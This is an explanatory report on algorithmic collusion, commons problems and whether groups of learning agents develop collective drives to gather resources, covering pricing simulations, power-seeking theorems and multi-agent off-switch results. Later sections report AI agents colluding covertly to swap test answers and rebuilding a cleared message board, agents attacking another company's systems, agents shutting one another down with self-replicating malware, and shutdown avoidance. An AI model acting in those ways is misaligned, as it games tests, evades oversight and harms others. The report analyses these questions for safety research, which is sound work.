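# Collusion and Collective Resource Acquisition Among Learning Agents: What the Evidence Shows

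## What collusion, commons problems and group drives are

Collusion is cooperation between parties who are supposed to compete, at somebody else's expense. Usually, a few sellers all keep their prices high, and their customers pay more. In a commons problem, parties fail to cooperate even though cooperating would benefit them all. For example, everyone who fishes a lake would be better off if all of them held back, but each takes too much and the fish run out. Economists developed both ideas to explain people and firms, but the ideas now also apply to software, because companies let programs set prices, trade and manage resources, and many of these programs adjust their behavior based on earlier results. Researchers have observed such programs keeping prices high together, depleting shared resources and taking up joint projects that nobody had assigned them.

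A group like that may act as a single agent with a drive to acquire more, but several more ordinary mechanisms can produce the same high prices or accumulated resources. Telling these explanations apart requires careful definitions.

### Agents that learn

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to results. Two quite different sorts of program fit that definition.

Reinforcement learning is the older kind. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) describes the basic loop, in which the agent takes an action, the environment returns a reward and a new situation, and the agent revises its rule for choosing actions to collect more reward over the long run. In Q-learning, the version used in much of the pricing research, the agent keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each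 situation. The agent starts with no knowledge of markets or rivals and stores whatever it learns in the table.

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts repeatedly, through tools or decisions. Experience can change its later behaviour by being added to the text the model reads before acting (the context) or by changing the model's internal parameters (the weights). *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a small open model that worked alone through 109 tasks, such as fixing faults in one code repository. Without adaptation, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Letting it read records of its earlier attempts, with the weights frozen, raised that to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it to 51.6%. Reading its own history was therefore a form of learning, and it accounted for nearly all of the improvement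 in this test. Agents usually learn this way in practice, because continual retraining is expensive and complicated, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) points out. Most of the language-model agents in the studies of collusion and shared resources do too.

In the pricing experiment of Lee (2026), *Who Leads and Who Collects*, each seller is a language model with a fixed instruction to maximise long-run profit. Its only memory in each round is a table of the last 20 rounds, plus a plan and an "insight" of at most 40 words each that it wrote the round before.

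This has two consequences for explaining how a group of such agents behaves. Deleting an agent's text makes it a novice again, so an experimenter can instantly replace an experienced agent with a newcomer. Agents that run on the same model differ only in their text, so they may act alike without ever having had any contact.

The agents that matter most here are loosely coupled, meaning that they have separate tasks, memories and rewards, have no central controller, and affect one another only through a market, a resource or messages. An example is four shops that each use their own pricing program. If a single company's program splits a job among ten helpers, the helpers are not loosely coupled, and their cooperation needs no explanation because they were set up to work together.

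### Tacit and explicit collusion

In explicit collusion, rivals agree through messages to fix prices or divide a market. In tacit collusion, they keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, remark that "tacit coordination" would be the better legal term, since it need not involve collusion in the legal sense. The law generally looks for an agreement, so high prices set by algorithms that never communicate are generally lawful, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes.

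Economists disagree about whether high prices alone count as collusion. On the stricter view, which Pai and colleagues share with the competition economist Joseph Harrington, firms collude only if their strategies reward a rival for keeping its price up and punish it for cutting. On the broader view, high prices count as collusive whatever rule produced them, because they harm customers. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) sets out both views and adopts the broader usage. Some cases fit only the broader definition. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) modelled two short-sighted firms that had no means of colluding, openly or tacitly, and their prices still rose repeatedly to collusive levels.

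The outcome view is probably the right one for a customer. But to judge whether a group has aims of its own, we have to look almost entirely at the mechanism, because the price provides very little evidence. This report therefore uses "tacit collusion" for the high prices and "reward-punishment strategy" for a rule that answers a rival's price cut with a temporary price war and then returns to the high price.

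### A worked example with four sellers

Lee's market makes the incentives concrete. Four sellers each offer one product, which costs 1 to make, and all set their prices at the same moment. Seller $i$'s share of the customers is

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_3)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_4)/0.25}+1}$$

and its profit is $(p_i-1)\,q_i$. Economists call this logit demand. A lower price wins customers from the others, though never all of them, because the products differ a little. (The 0.25 governs how much they differ.) The 1 at the end of the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing.

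Two prices serve as landmarks. The competitive price, or Nash price, is the one at which no seller can gain by changing its own price alone in a single round. Here it is 1.33, and each seller earns 0.0815. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. It is 2.05, each seller earns 0.2011, and nearly a quarter of the customers go without. The collusion index measures where a market lies between the two:

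$$\Delta=\frac{\text{average profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit}-\text{competitive profit}}$$

If the four sellers earn 0.17 each on average, then $\Delta=(0.17-0.0815)/(0.2011-0.0815)\approx 0.74$. Their gain is about three quarters of what a perfect cartel would add to their profits.

Because the index is computed from profits, it can mislead when prices are very high. If all four sellers charge 3.00, most customers leave, each seller earns about 0.03, and the index drops to roughly −0.4. That looks like fierce competition, although buyers are paying far more than a cartel would charge. Lee therefore also reports the same ratio computed from prices.

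Now let all four charge the monopoly price, and let one of them consider a cut to 1.50. Its share of customers jumps from 19% to 68% and its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, while each rival falls to 0.08. In a single round the cut plainly pays. What might stop it is the future. Suppose the rivals follow a trigger strategy, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trace to the economist James Friedman: hold the high price until anyone defects, then charge the competitive price forever. Suppose also that a seller values profit one round from now at $\delta$ times profit today, where the discount factor $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. Holding the price is then worth

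$$0.2011+0.2011\,\delta+0.2011\,\delta^2+\dots=\frac{0.2011}{1-\delta}$$

and cutting is worth one good round followed by competitive profits:

$$0.3419+\frac{0.0815\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Holding is worth more whenever

$$\delta>\frac{0.3419-0.2011}{0.3419-0.0815}\approx 0.54$$

With $\delta=0.9$, a seller earns a total of 2.01 by keeping the monopoly price and 1.08 by cutting to 1.50, so the cut is a bad mistake. With $\delta=0.5$, the totals are 0.40 and 0.42, so the cut just pays. The most profitable single cut is to about 1.60, which earns 0.355 in the period of the cut, so the monopoly price is safe from every cut only when $\delta$ is above about 0.56. In the textbook case that Ivaldi and colleagues work through, all products are identical, so a seller that cuts its price takes the whole market, and the threshold with four sellers is 0.75.

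For the threat to work, the sellers must also be willing to carry it out. They are willing to return to the competitive price, because once the others charge 1.33, no seller can do better than to charge 1.33 too. A temporary price war below that level hurts the punishers as well, so they need a further reason to take part, such as the return to high prices afterwards.

Software that changes prices every day can easily meet a threshold of 0.56. If $\delta$ reflects only the interest rate, tomorrow's profit is worth almost exactly as much as today's, so $\delta$ is very close to 1. A classic result, the folk theorem, shows that sufficiently patient players who can observe one another can sustain many different outcomes, including high prices. But the theorem does not predict which outcome a given set of sellers will reach, or whether a learning program would discover a trigger strategy, so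 these questions require experiments.

### Commons problems

A common-pool resource is a stock that many can draw on and that each withdrawal reduces for the others, such as a fishery, a pasture or a shared budget of computing time. Whoever takes an extra unit keeps all of it but bears only a fraction of the damage, so each user has reason to take more than is good for the group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) classes this as a social dilemma, a situation in which selfish incentives diverge from the collective good. Colluding sellers have overcome such a dilemma among themselves, in a way that harms outsiders. Agents empty a shared lake of fish when they fail to overcome one, so a group can consume resources rapidly because its members do not cooperate.

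### Four explanations for a group that gains resources

There are at least four ways a set of agents could end up with more money, stock or computing power than anyone intended.

With **separate individual incentives**, each agent does what benefits it, and would do much the same if the others ignored it. The result for the group, good or ruinous, is only the combined effect of these separate choices. The emptied lake is usually an example.

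In a **strategic equilibrium**, each agent does what is best for itself given how the others will respond. The four sellers with their trigger strategy are an example. They show the same restraint as a cartel, but each acts for its own profit and would cut its price if it expected no retaliation.

**Correlated behaviour** occurs when agents act alike because they share a model, a prompt or an environment, not because they are responding to each other. Hammond and colleagues observe that two systems' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. With language models, the common cause is often a shared set of weights. The resulting behaviour can look like teamwork. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites work by Hayler and colleagues in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves in very simple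 games and poorly with other models.

A **collective drive** is a group's tendency to gain or keep resources beyond what its members' separate incentives, shared model and common circumstances explain. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the general idea with termites. It makes little sense to say that one termite aims to build a mound, but attributing that aim to the colony predicts its behavior very well. They suggest that groups of AI agents might similarly come to seek power or preserve themselves. The usual reason to expect this of single agents is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. As of early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

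Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn the termite idea into a test. A group counts as an agent to the extent that treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does, including after someone intervenes. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, whose votes set each country's level of pollution. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent. When the median vote decided, the prediction error was 89% smaller than for a forecast that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, treating each country as one agent gave worse predictions than that forecast. Collective agency in this sense comes in degrees and depends on how the members' choices combine. The definition also has to exclude trivial cases, since anything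 counts as an agent if one describes it as indifferent between all outcomes.

The test is a good one, but passing it does not establish a collective drive. Treating Lee's four sellers at 2.05 as a single monopolist predicts their prices correctly, quite possibly even after a change in costs. The prediction fails only under the right intervention, such as making the sellers impatient. With $\delta$ at 0.4, a monopolist would still charge 2.05, but four separate sellers relying on the trigger strategy could no longer hold that price.

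### What would count as evidence of a collective drive

Four observations would favour a collective drive over the other explanations: the pattern persists after members are replaced, it persists after the incentive that started it is removed, it carries over to new tasks, and it leads members to sacrifice their own objectives. The table shows roughly what to expect under each explanation.

| What changes | Separate incentives | Strategic equilibrium | Correlated behaviour | Collective drive |
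|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent built on a different model replaces a member | Continues if the newcomer has the same incentives | Continues only if the newcomer learns the strategy | Weakens | Continues |
| The reward for the pattern ends | Stops | Stops | Can continue as a habit of the model | Continues |
| The group gets an unrelated task | Depends on the new rewards | Must form again from nothing | Continues if the model has the habit there too | Continues |
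| Taking part costs a member more than it ever returns | Member drops out | Member drops out | Either | Member stays and pays |

None of these marks is strong evidence alone, and how much each one shows depends on the details of the experiment. For example, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso test replacement by pairing each trained pricing agent with one that learned in a different market, with learning switched off. If high prices survive, each agent's strategy works outside its original pair; if they collapse, the strategy was a convention between the two original partners. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) instead replaces one agent with a fresh agent of the same model, while its partner keeps its history. Survival is harder to interpret in this design, because a newcomer with identical weights might have adopted the same pattern anyway. A newcomer built on a different model would provide a stronger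 test.

Agents may keep colluding after the reward is removed only because of inertia. A language-model agent that reads twenty rounds of its own collusion before each decision may continue the pattern because text tends to continue as it began. *Sticky Collusion* checks for this inertia, and a study without such a check cannot rule it out. Tests of transfer to a new task also need a comparison group of agents that use the same model but have no shared past. If those agents behave the same way on the new task, the group's history does not explain the behavior.

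Sacrifice is the best sign of a group drive, because neither self-interest nor equilibrium play would produce it, but it is also the easiest sign to misread. A seller that gives up profit in a price war sacrifices nothing if the war restores high prices later, so only a net loss over the whole run counts. Many language models are also trained to be helpful, which can make a single agent generous towards strangers in the first round, before there is any group to serve.

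## Whether arguments for power-seeking carry over to groups

Instrumental convergence is the main theoretical reason to expect an artificial agent to gather resources that nobody told it to gather. Theorists developed the argument for single agents, and applying it to a group takes a doubtful extra step. The single-agent argument also has gaps, which any version for groups would share.

### The argument for a single agent

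In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that capable goal-seeking systems would have certain "basic AI drives" unless their designers counteracted them. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, list these as self-improvement, preserving one's own goals, self-protection, acquiring resources and economically rational behaviour. Even a system that wanted only to calculate digits of π would do better with more computers and with nobody around who might switch it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012, and it has roughly three steps:

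1. The agent has final goals and picks whatever actions it expects to serve them best.
2. Some means, such as money, information, computing power and staying in operation, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
3. Many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue those means, whatever their final goals are.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) sets out two more premises needed to get from there to a catastrophe. The first is that developers cannot tell, before they deploy an agent, whether training has removed the tendency. The second is that the agent is capable enough for its pursuit of power to do great harm. Pricing programs could accumulate money even if both premises were false, so the first three steps matter most for them.

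### The theorems on optimal policies

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the second step into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates their model before criticising it. An agent moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward $R$ in each, and discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, much as a seller discounts later profits. Let $V^*_R(s)$ be the total discounted reward that the agent collects from state $s$ onward if it acts optimally. The power of a state is then an average over all the reward functions the agent might have:

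$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues proved that, for "most" reward functions, a state that leaves more options open has at least as much power as one that leaves fewer. They also proved that moving towards more options is optimal at least as often as moving towards fewer, provided that no other first move leads to either set of options. Here "most" means that if you shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set of options as the smaller one.

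Suppose a very patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them, so the agent stays on in the other four. With 99 states in the room and 100 different rewards, the agent stays on in 99% of the arrangements. It gets no reward for survival itself, but it usually stays on because shutdown is only one of the many states where it could end up.

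The theorems assume a single decision-maker that perfectly maximises one reward function in an environment whose rules stay fixed. Any other agents are part of that environment. Extrapolating from the results, Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they did not prove it.

### Power does not rank every option

Tarsney defends a version of the thesis on weaker assumptions. The agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events leading to outcomes, and it maximises the expected value of a utility function over those outcomes. Each strategy gives it a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. A position gives more power when it makes a larger set of lotteries available. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random under three conditions: the draw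 favours no outcome in advance, it excludes no region of possible utility functions, and it almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger one. If the larger position extends the smaller one in every direction, the random agent is practically certain to choose it, and would accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Money and computing power might extend an agent's options in this way, though Tarsney admits that this is quite idealised.

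Real choices usually open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no complete ranking of positions, by power or by anything else, guarantees that a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one outcome and then draws evenly from the other three. Position B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with utility 0 for one outcome and 1 for the others, gets an expected utility of 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the others, gets 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, nobody can say which position agents will tend to seek.

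The thesis predicts more when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many competing parties, where seeking power is risky and requires the agent to give up other things it wants. The thesis may predict little about what agents will do in that world. Loosely coupled agents in a market or around a shared resource are in a situation much closer to the second.

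Most pricing experiments could not test the thesis anyway, because their designers tell each seller to maximise profit. A seller that gathers money is only pursuing its assigned goal. A test needs agents that gather something their task does not reward.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad mainly objects to the move from the second step, that power raises the chance of realising a goal (which Thorstad calls Goal Realization), to the third, that agents will pursue power (Goal Pursuit). Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent with several goals will not necessarily do whatever serves one of them at the expense of the others. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering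 humanity.

One of Thorstad's three objections to using the theorems to fill the gap is that they mostly concern avoiding shutdown, and the step from there to seizing resources is the unproved conjecture. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that taking over might even reduce an agent's options, since it could leave fewer other agents to interact with.

Another objection comes from a thought experiment in which the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If the network is big enough, Turner's second theorem implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy fix for shutdown avoidance. But if a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, and the prediction is therefore wrong, then counting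 states is a poor guide to behaviour. The same objection applies to the room with 99 states above, because the agent's supposed preference for staying on disappears if the room is described as one state.

Thorstad's last objection is probably the most damaging, because it applies however one describes the states. Shuffling an agent's rewards shows what other possible agents would do, but the actual agent acts on the rewards it has. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe a robber, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. The likelihood of power-seeking depends on which goals training tends to produce, and the theorems do not model training.

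Thorstad is fairly optimistic about that. When GPT-4o was asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act in the middle of a task, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during cybersecurity tests. Training might also lead a model to seek power for its own sake. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that a model could acquire this tendency from reinforcement learning or from the persona it adopts, and then competently carry out dangerous steps of a plan that had no chance of working. Objections to instrumental convergence do not apply to this possibility, because the model would not be seeking power as a means to something else.

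### From one agent to many

The argument for power-seeking starts from a goal, which a group may not have. Suppose three agents vote on how to spend a shared budget. The first prefers computing time, then data, then storage. The second prefers data, then storage, then computing time. The third prefers storage, then computing time, then data. The group then prefers computing time to data, data to storage, and storage to computing time, each by two votes to one. No utility function can represent these circular preferences, so the results of Turner and Tarsney do not apply to the group, although they may apply to each member. If the group paid a small fee for every switch that a majority wanted, it would keep cycling through the three options and losing money.

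The members' separate drives for power also do not add up to a drive of the group. Tarsney points out that agents do not always have to compete for power. If friends all defer to one another about pizza toppings, each has complete power over the order. But when agents want different things and will not defer, one agent's power comes at least partly at another's expense. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an example from an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Agents sharing a codebase had orders to convert it to different programming languages, and they tried to shut one another down, in some cases with self-replicating malware. Members of a group who pursue the same means to different ends can therefore come into conflict.

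Some groups behave as if they had one goal, even a goal that no member has. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a standard learning system with two parts. The actor chooses actions that the critic will score highly, and the critic is trained to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims to maximise the reward itself, but the researchers prove that the pair acts as a single agent that maximises it.

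They also prove that the members of a group do not form a collective agent, except in a trivial sense, if no member changes its policy in response to changes in the others' policies or in the surrounding rules. The proof assumes that the description of the group preserves all the information on which the group acts. For example, a thousand copies of a program with a fixed policy of hoarding computing time could take a great deal of it without being a collective agent. Learning agents do adapt to one another, so the theorem does not settle whether they form collective agents.

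### Safe members, unsafe group

Groups can also lack a property that every member has. An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it and switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group. In their model an agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. It does not know how much its action is worth to the human, but believes that the value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The human knows the true value but sometimes errs, and a parameter $\beta$ measures how often. Waiting protects against a harmful action, at the risk that the human wrongly vetoes a good one. The agent prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

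$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Let $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, so the limit is 1. Two agents each expect their own action to be worth 0.8, and each would wait if the other were switched off. Suppose the two actions together are worth 0.5 more than the sum of their separate values. If either agent acts, the other expects its own action to add 1.3, which is over the limit, so it acts without waiting. Both acting is therefore an equilibrium, although each agent would pass a test if tested alone.

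If the values add up, each action still contributes 0.8 and both agents wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that individual corrigibility guarantees group corrigibility in this additive case, and show that the guarantee fails in several cases where values do not add. Actions in real tasks often help or hinder each other, so tests of single agents are a poor guide to groups. The failure arises from each agent comparing its own options, without any group drive. If both agents believed that the human never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as acting.

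### Routes to accumulation without a single goal

A group that does not meet the premises could still gather resources. The simplest way is through an equilibrium among self-interested members, like that of the four sellers who hold the monopoly price. Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents that seem aligned individually can drift into this kind of collusion because each successfully pursues its assigned goal. But self-interested agents can also empty a shared lake, so one cannot predict from self-interest alone whether the group will end up richer or poorer.

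Goals could also spread from member to member. If enough agents adopted the same goal, the group would come closer to meeting the premises. Newcomers could also pick up the goal from the messages they read, in which case replacing members would not remove it. Anderson thinks this spread could be dangerous but concedes that its strength is unclear. The agents in the July 2026 incident probably found their shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have reinforced that tendency more than created it. Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found such spread easy to mitigate at present, though this may only mean that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

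Selection can favor persistent groups even if their members share no goal at the start. Suppose ten out of 100 groups have a 90% chance of re-forming each time someone breaks them up, and the other ninety have a 30% chance. After three rounds of break-ups, about seven of the persistent groups and two or three of the others remain. The persistent groups' share has risen from 10% to 75%, though no group has changed its aims.

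### Formation, drift and selection

Anderson argues that rogue swarms (groups of agents that coordinate without permission) will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The argument combines the spread of goals with selection, and its core loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on the risk of indirect takeover by agent swarms.

The argument begins with why groups form. An ambitious goal takes more computing power, intelligence and access than one agent has, so an agent with such a goal has more reason to recruit others. In the July incident, agents seem to have looked for others mainly after getting stuck. That fits the argument, but it fits equally well with agents seeking help on hard tasks whatever their ambitions. Anderson replies that as capabilities grow, agents will manage modest goals alone, and those that still get stuck will mostly be the ambitious ones.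 That is plausible, but people will presumably also assign harder tasks to more capable agents, so agents will keep getting stuck on ordinary work.

Drift is the more speculative part. If agents in a swarm occasionally acquire new goals, those with more ambitious goals have more reason to seek influence, so their goals should spread further. Anderson concedes that the incident counts against this argument, because the swarm kept to its modest aim of getting the answers to its tests. It is also unknown whether ambitious goals spread more readily than modest ones when their holders try equally hard to spread them.

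Finally, selection favours swarms that survive disruption. OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set up another. Anderson infers that surviving swarms will be more covert and more persistent, "and thus more ambitious". The inference about ambition is the weakest. A swarm can persist for a long time by quietly swapping test answers, and taking over more and more computers makes it easier to notice, so pressure to stay hidden could just as well favour modest goals. One rebuilt board is also little evidence of selection, because similar agents facing the same obstacle might have found the same solution twice.

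Anderson suggests that the effect could build up over longer periods because records of such incidents will enter the data on which companies train later models, and each generation might then form swarms slightly more readily. Anderson does not expect a large effect. Even if one appeared, the tendency would be in the weights of each new model, so a test on agents with no shared history could detect it.

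## Simulated markets where pricing algorithms learn by trial and error

Pricing programs that use Q-learning are among the simplest agents for testing whether agents need a shared goal to achieve a shared gain. They learn nothing from human text, so they cannot have picked up the idea of a cartel from it, and each one keeps only a table of numbers about its own profits. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. Two such programs competed in a simulated market until their behaviour settled, and prices almost always ended up above the competitive level, usually well above it.

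### How the experiment works

The market uses the same demand formula and numbers as the earlier four-seller example, but with two sellers. This makes the competitive price about 1.47, where each seller earns 0.223 a round, and the monopoly price about 1.93, where each earns 0.337. Q-learning needs a finite list of actions, so each seller picks from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Both pick at the same time.

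Each seller remembers only the two prices from the previous round, which can form 15 × 15 = 225 pairs. The seller's table has a row for each pair and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge next, which makes 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit the seller will earn if it charges that price now and prices as well as it can afterwards. Calvano and colleagues initially filled the cells with the profits a seller would expect against a rival pricing at random.

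After every round the seller revises one cell:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\pi_t+\delta\max_{a'}Q_t(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the pair of prices from the previous round, $a$ is the price the seller has just charged, and $Q_t(s,a)$ is the old estimate for that cell. The seller's profit this round is $\pi_t$. The new pair $s'$ contains the prices both sellers have just charged, and the maximum is the highest estimate in the row for $s'$ across every price $a'$ the seller could charge next. The discount factor $\delta$ is 0.95. The learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of new experience relative to old.

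Suppose both sellers charged 1.93 last round and do so again, and the estimate for that cell is 6.00, the highest in its row. With $\alpha=0.15$, the new estimate is

$$0.85\times 6.00+0.15\times(0.337+0.95\times 6.00)\approx 6.006$$

Earning 0.337 in every round forever is worth about 6.75. The estimate has moved less than a hundredth of the way toward that value, and the other 3,374 cells have not changed, so Q-learning is very slow.

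A seller that always charged the price with the highest estimate would learn little about the other prices. So in round $t$ each seller picks a price at random with probability $\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}$, and otherwise charges the price with the highest estimate. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, $\beta$ is 0.000004, so a seller still picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, 14% of the time after 500,000 and 2% of the time after a million.

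No general theorem guarantees that two such learners will converge, because each faces an opponent that keeps changing. The researchers therefore counted a session as converged when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row, and they stopped sessions that had not converged after a billion rounds. They tried 10,000 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with 1,000 sessions each, and nearly all the sessions converged. This took 850,000 rounds on average at the midpoint of the range, and from about 400,000 to several million elsewhere.

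After convergence, the collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the range, and 0.85 in the main setting. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Some of that decline probably comes from poorer learning, since the table grows to about 50,000 cells with three sellers and over 750,000 with four. When three sellers had more time to explore, the index rose to nearly 0.75.

These averages combine very different outcomes. In the main setting, both sellers ended up at the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37% they settled on different constant prices, and in the rest their prices cycled. *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* (Siegieda, 2026) criticises simulation studies for averaging such results, since game theory predicts many possible equilibria.

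### Forcing a price cut

High prices might only mean that the programs had failed to discover a profitable price cut. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller in each trained pair to cut its price for a single round. That seller then returned to its learned rule, while its rival followed its own learned rule throughout.

In sessions where both sellers had settled on 1.78, the most common shared price, if one seller is forced to cut to 1.58, both charge about 1.55 in the next round. The rival cuts its price in response, and the first seller also stays low, although its learned rule could return it to 1.78 immediately. Prices then climb, and in most cases the price war is over after five to seven rounds. It is fairly mild, since prices on average stay above the competitive 1.47. But the seller that cut first loses more in the price war than it gained from the cut, and its discounted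 profits fall by 3–4% on average. Cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

Small cuts give better evidence of punishment. If the forced cut is only to 1.74, both sellers still drop to about 1.55 in the next round. If prices were just drifting back to their resting point after a disturbance, they would have risen from 1.74.

Calvano and colleagues use the stricter definition of collusion, which counts high prices only if a reward-punishment strategy supports them, and they conclude that these programs collude. They also base this conclusion on how well each seller responds to the other. In about half the sessions in the main setting, each seller's rule was an exact best response to its rival's at the prices they charged. On average, the sellers fell short of the best response by only 0.2% of profit, so a cleverer competitor would have gained little by exploiting them.

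The researchers then removed the conditions that punishment depends on. Sellers with no memory cannot respond to a price cut, and their index was only slightly above the level of about 0.12 that the coarse price list alone could produce. Sellers with a memory but a discount factor of 0.35 reached 0.16. When the discount factor fell further, the index rose slightly, although theory predicts that short-sighted sellers will compete harder. The researchers suspect that a lower discount factor also changes the effective speed of learning. If so, quirks of the learning process can also raise prices. Economists still dispute how much of the main result comes from such quirks.

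None of the programs learned a trigger strategy like the one in the four-seller example. Random exploration would eventually have set off its permanent punishment and left the pair with low profits. The programs learned more forgiving strategies, and in 92% of sessions prices returned to their usual level from any of the 225 possible starting pairs of prices.

### Taking turns and changing conditions

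Competing firms seldom change their prices at exactly the same instant. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two sellers take turns, so that each price stayed in force for two rounds. Their products were identical and cost nothing to make, and the cheaper seller got all the customers. Each could charge one of seven prices from 0 to 1 and looked only at its rival's current price. The term in square brackets in the update formula therefore covers two rounds of profit:

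$$\pi_t+\delta\,\pi_{t+1}+\delta^2\max_{a'}Q_t(s',a')$$

Out of 1,000 runs of 500,000 rounds each, 667 ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, including 241 at the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit. In those 241 runs, Klein forced one seller to cut its price. The rival undercut in return, and prices spiralled down for a few rounds before jumping back to the monopoly level. The seller that had cut first lost money overall.

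When the sellers could choose from 25 prices, almost none of the runs ended in an equilibrium. Prices fell in small steps until one seller raised its price by a large amount and the slide began again, a pattern economists call an Edgeworth cycle. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but the same seller always made the costly jump, and the other benefited without bearing that cost. A failure to learn explains this better than self-sacrifice for the group, because the less profitable seller could have earned more by using a different rule against the same rival.

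Calvano and colleagues also tested how random changes to their own market affected the index. Shifts in demand that the sellers could not see in advance lowered it from 0.85 to 0.80, and larger shifts lowered it to 0.70. The index fell furthest, to below 0.60, when an extra seller entered and left at random, and many price cuts became profitable. Costs that fluctuate separately for each seller could be even harder to handle, since a rival's low price might reflect a fall in its costs or an attempt to take customers. Sellers would then start needless price wars if they punished every cut and invite more cuts if they ignored them. Calvano and colleagues left the case of lasting, firm-specific cost changes for later work.

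### Electricity markets

Punishment should also be harder when sellers cannot see what their rivals did, a condition economists call imperfect monitoring. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated such a market with four power plants on a grid of seven locations. In each round, the plants state the price they want, and the grid operator meets demand at the lowest stated cost that the power lines allow. Each plant is a neural-network learner that observes its own output, its own profit and the price at every location, but not the other plants' offers.

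The researchers trained the plants for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 versions of the market, which differed in demand, in how much the plants' costs varied, and in whether the capacity of the lines mattered. Prices were only modestly above the competitive level when line capacity didn't matter and much higher when it did, especially if demand was high and the plants had similar costs. But a congested line can give a plant market power without any coordination, because customers behind the bottleneck have nowhere else to buy.

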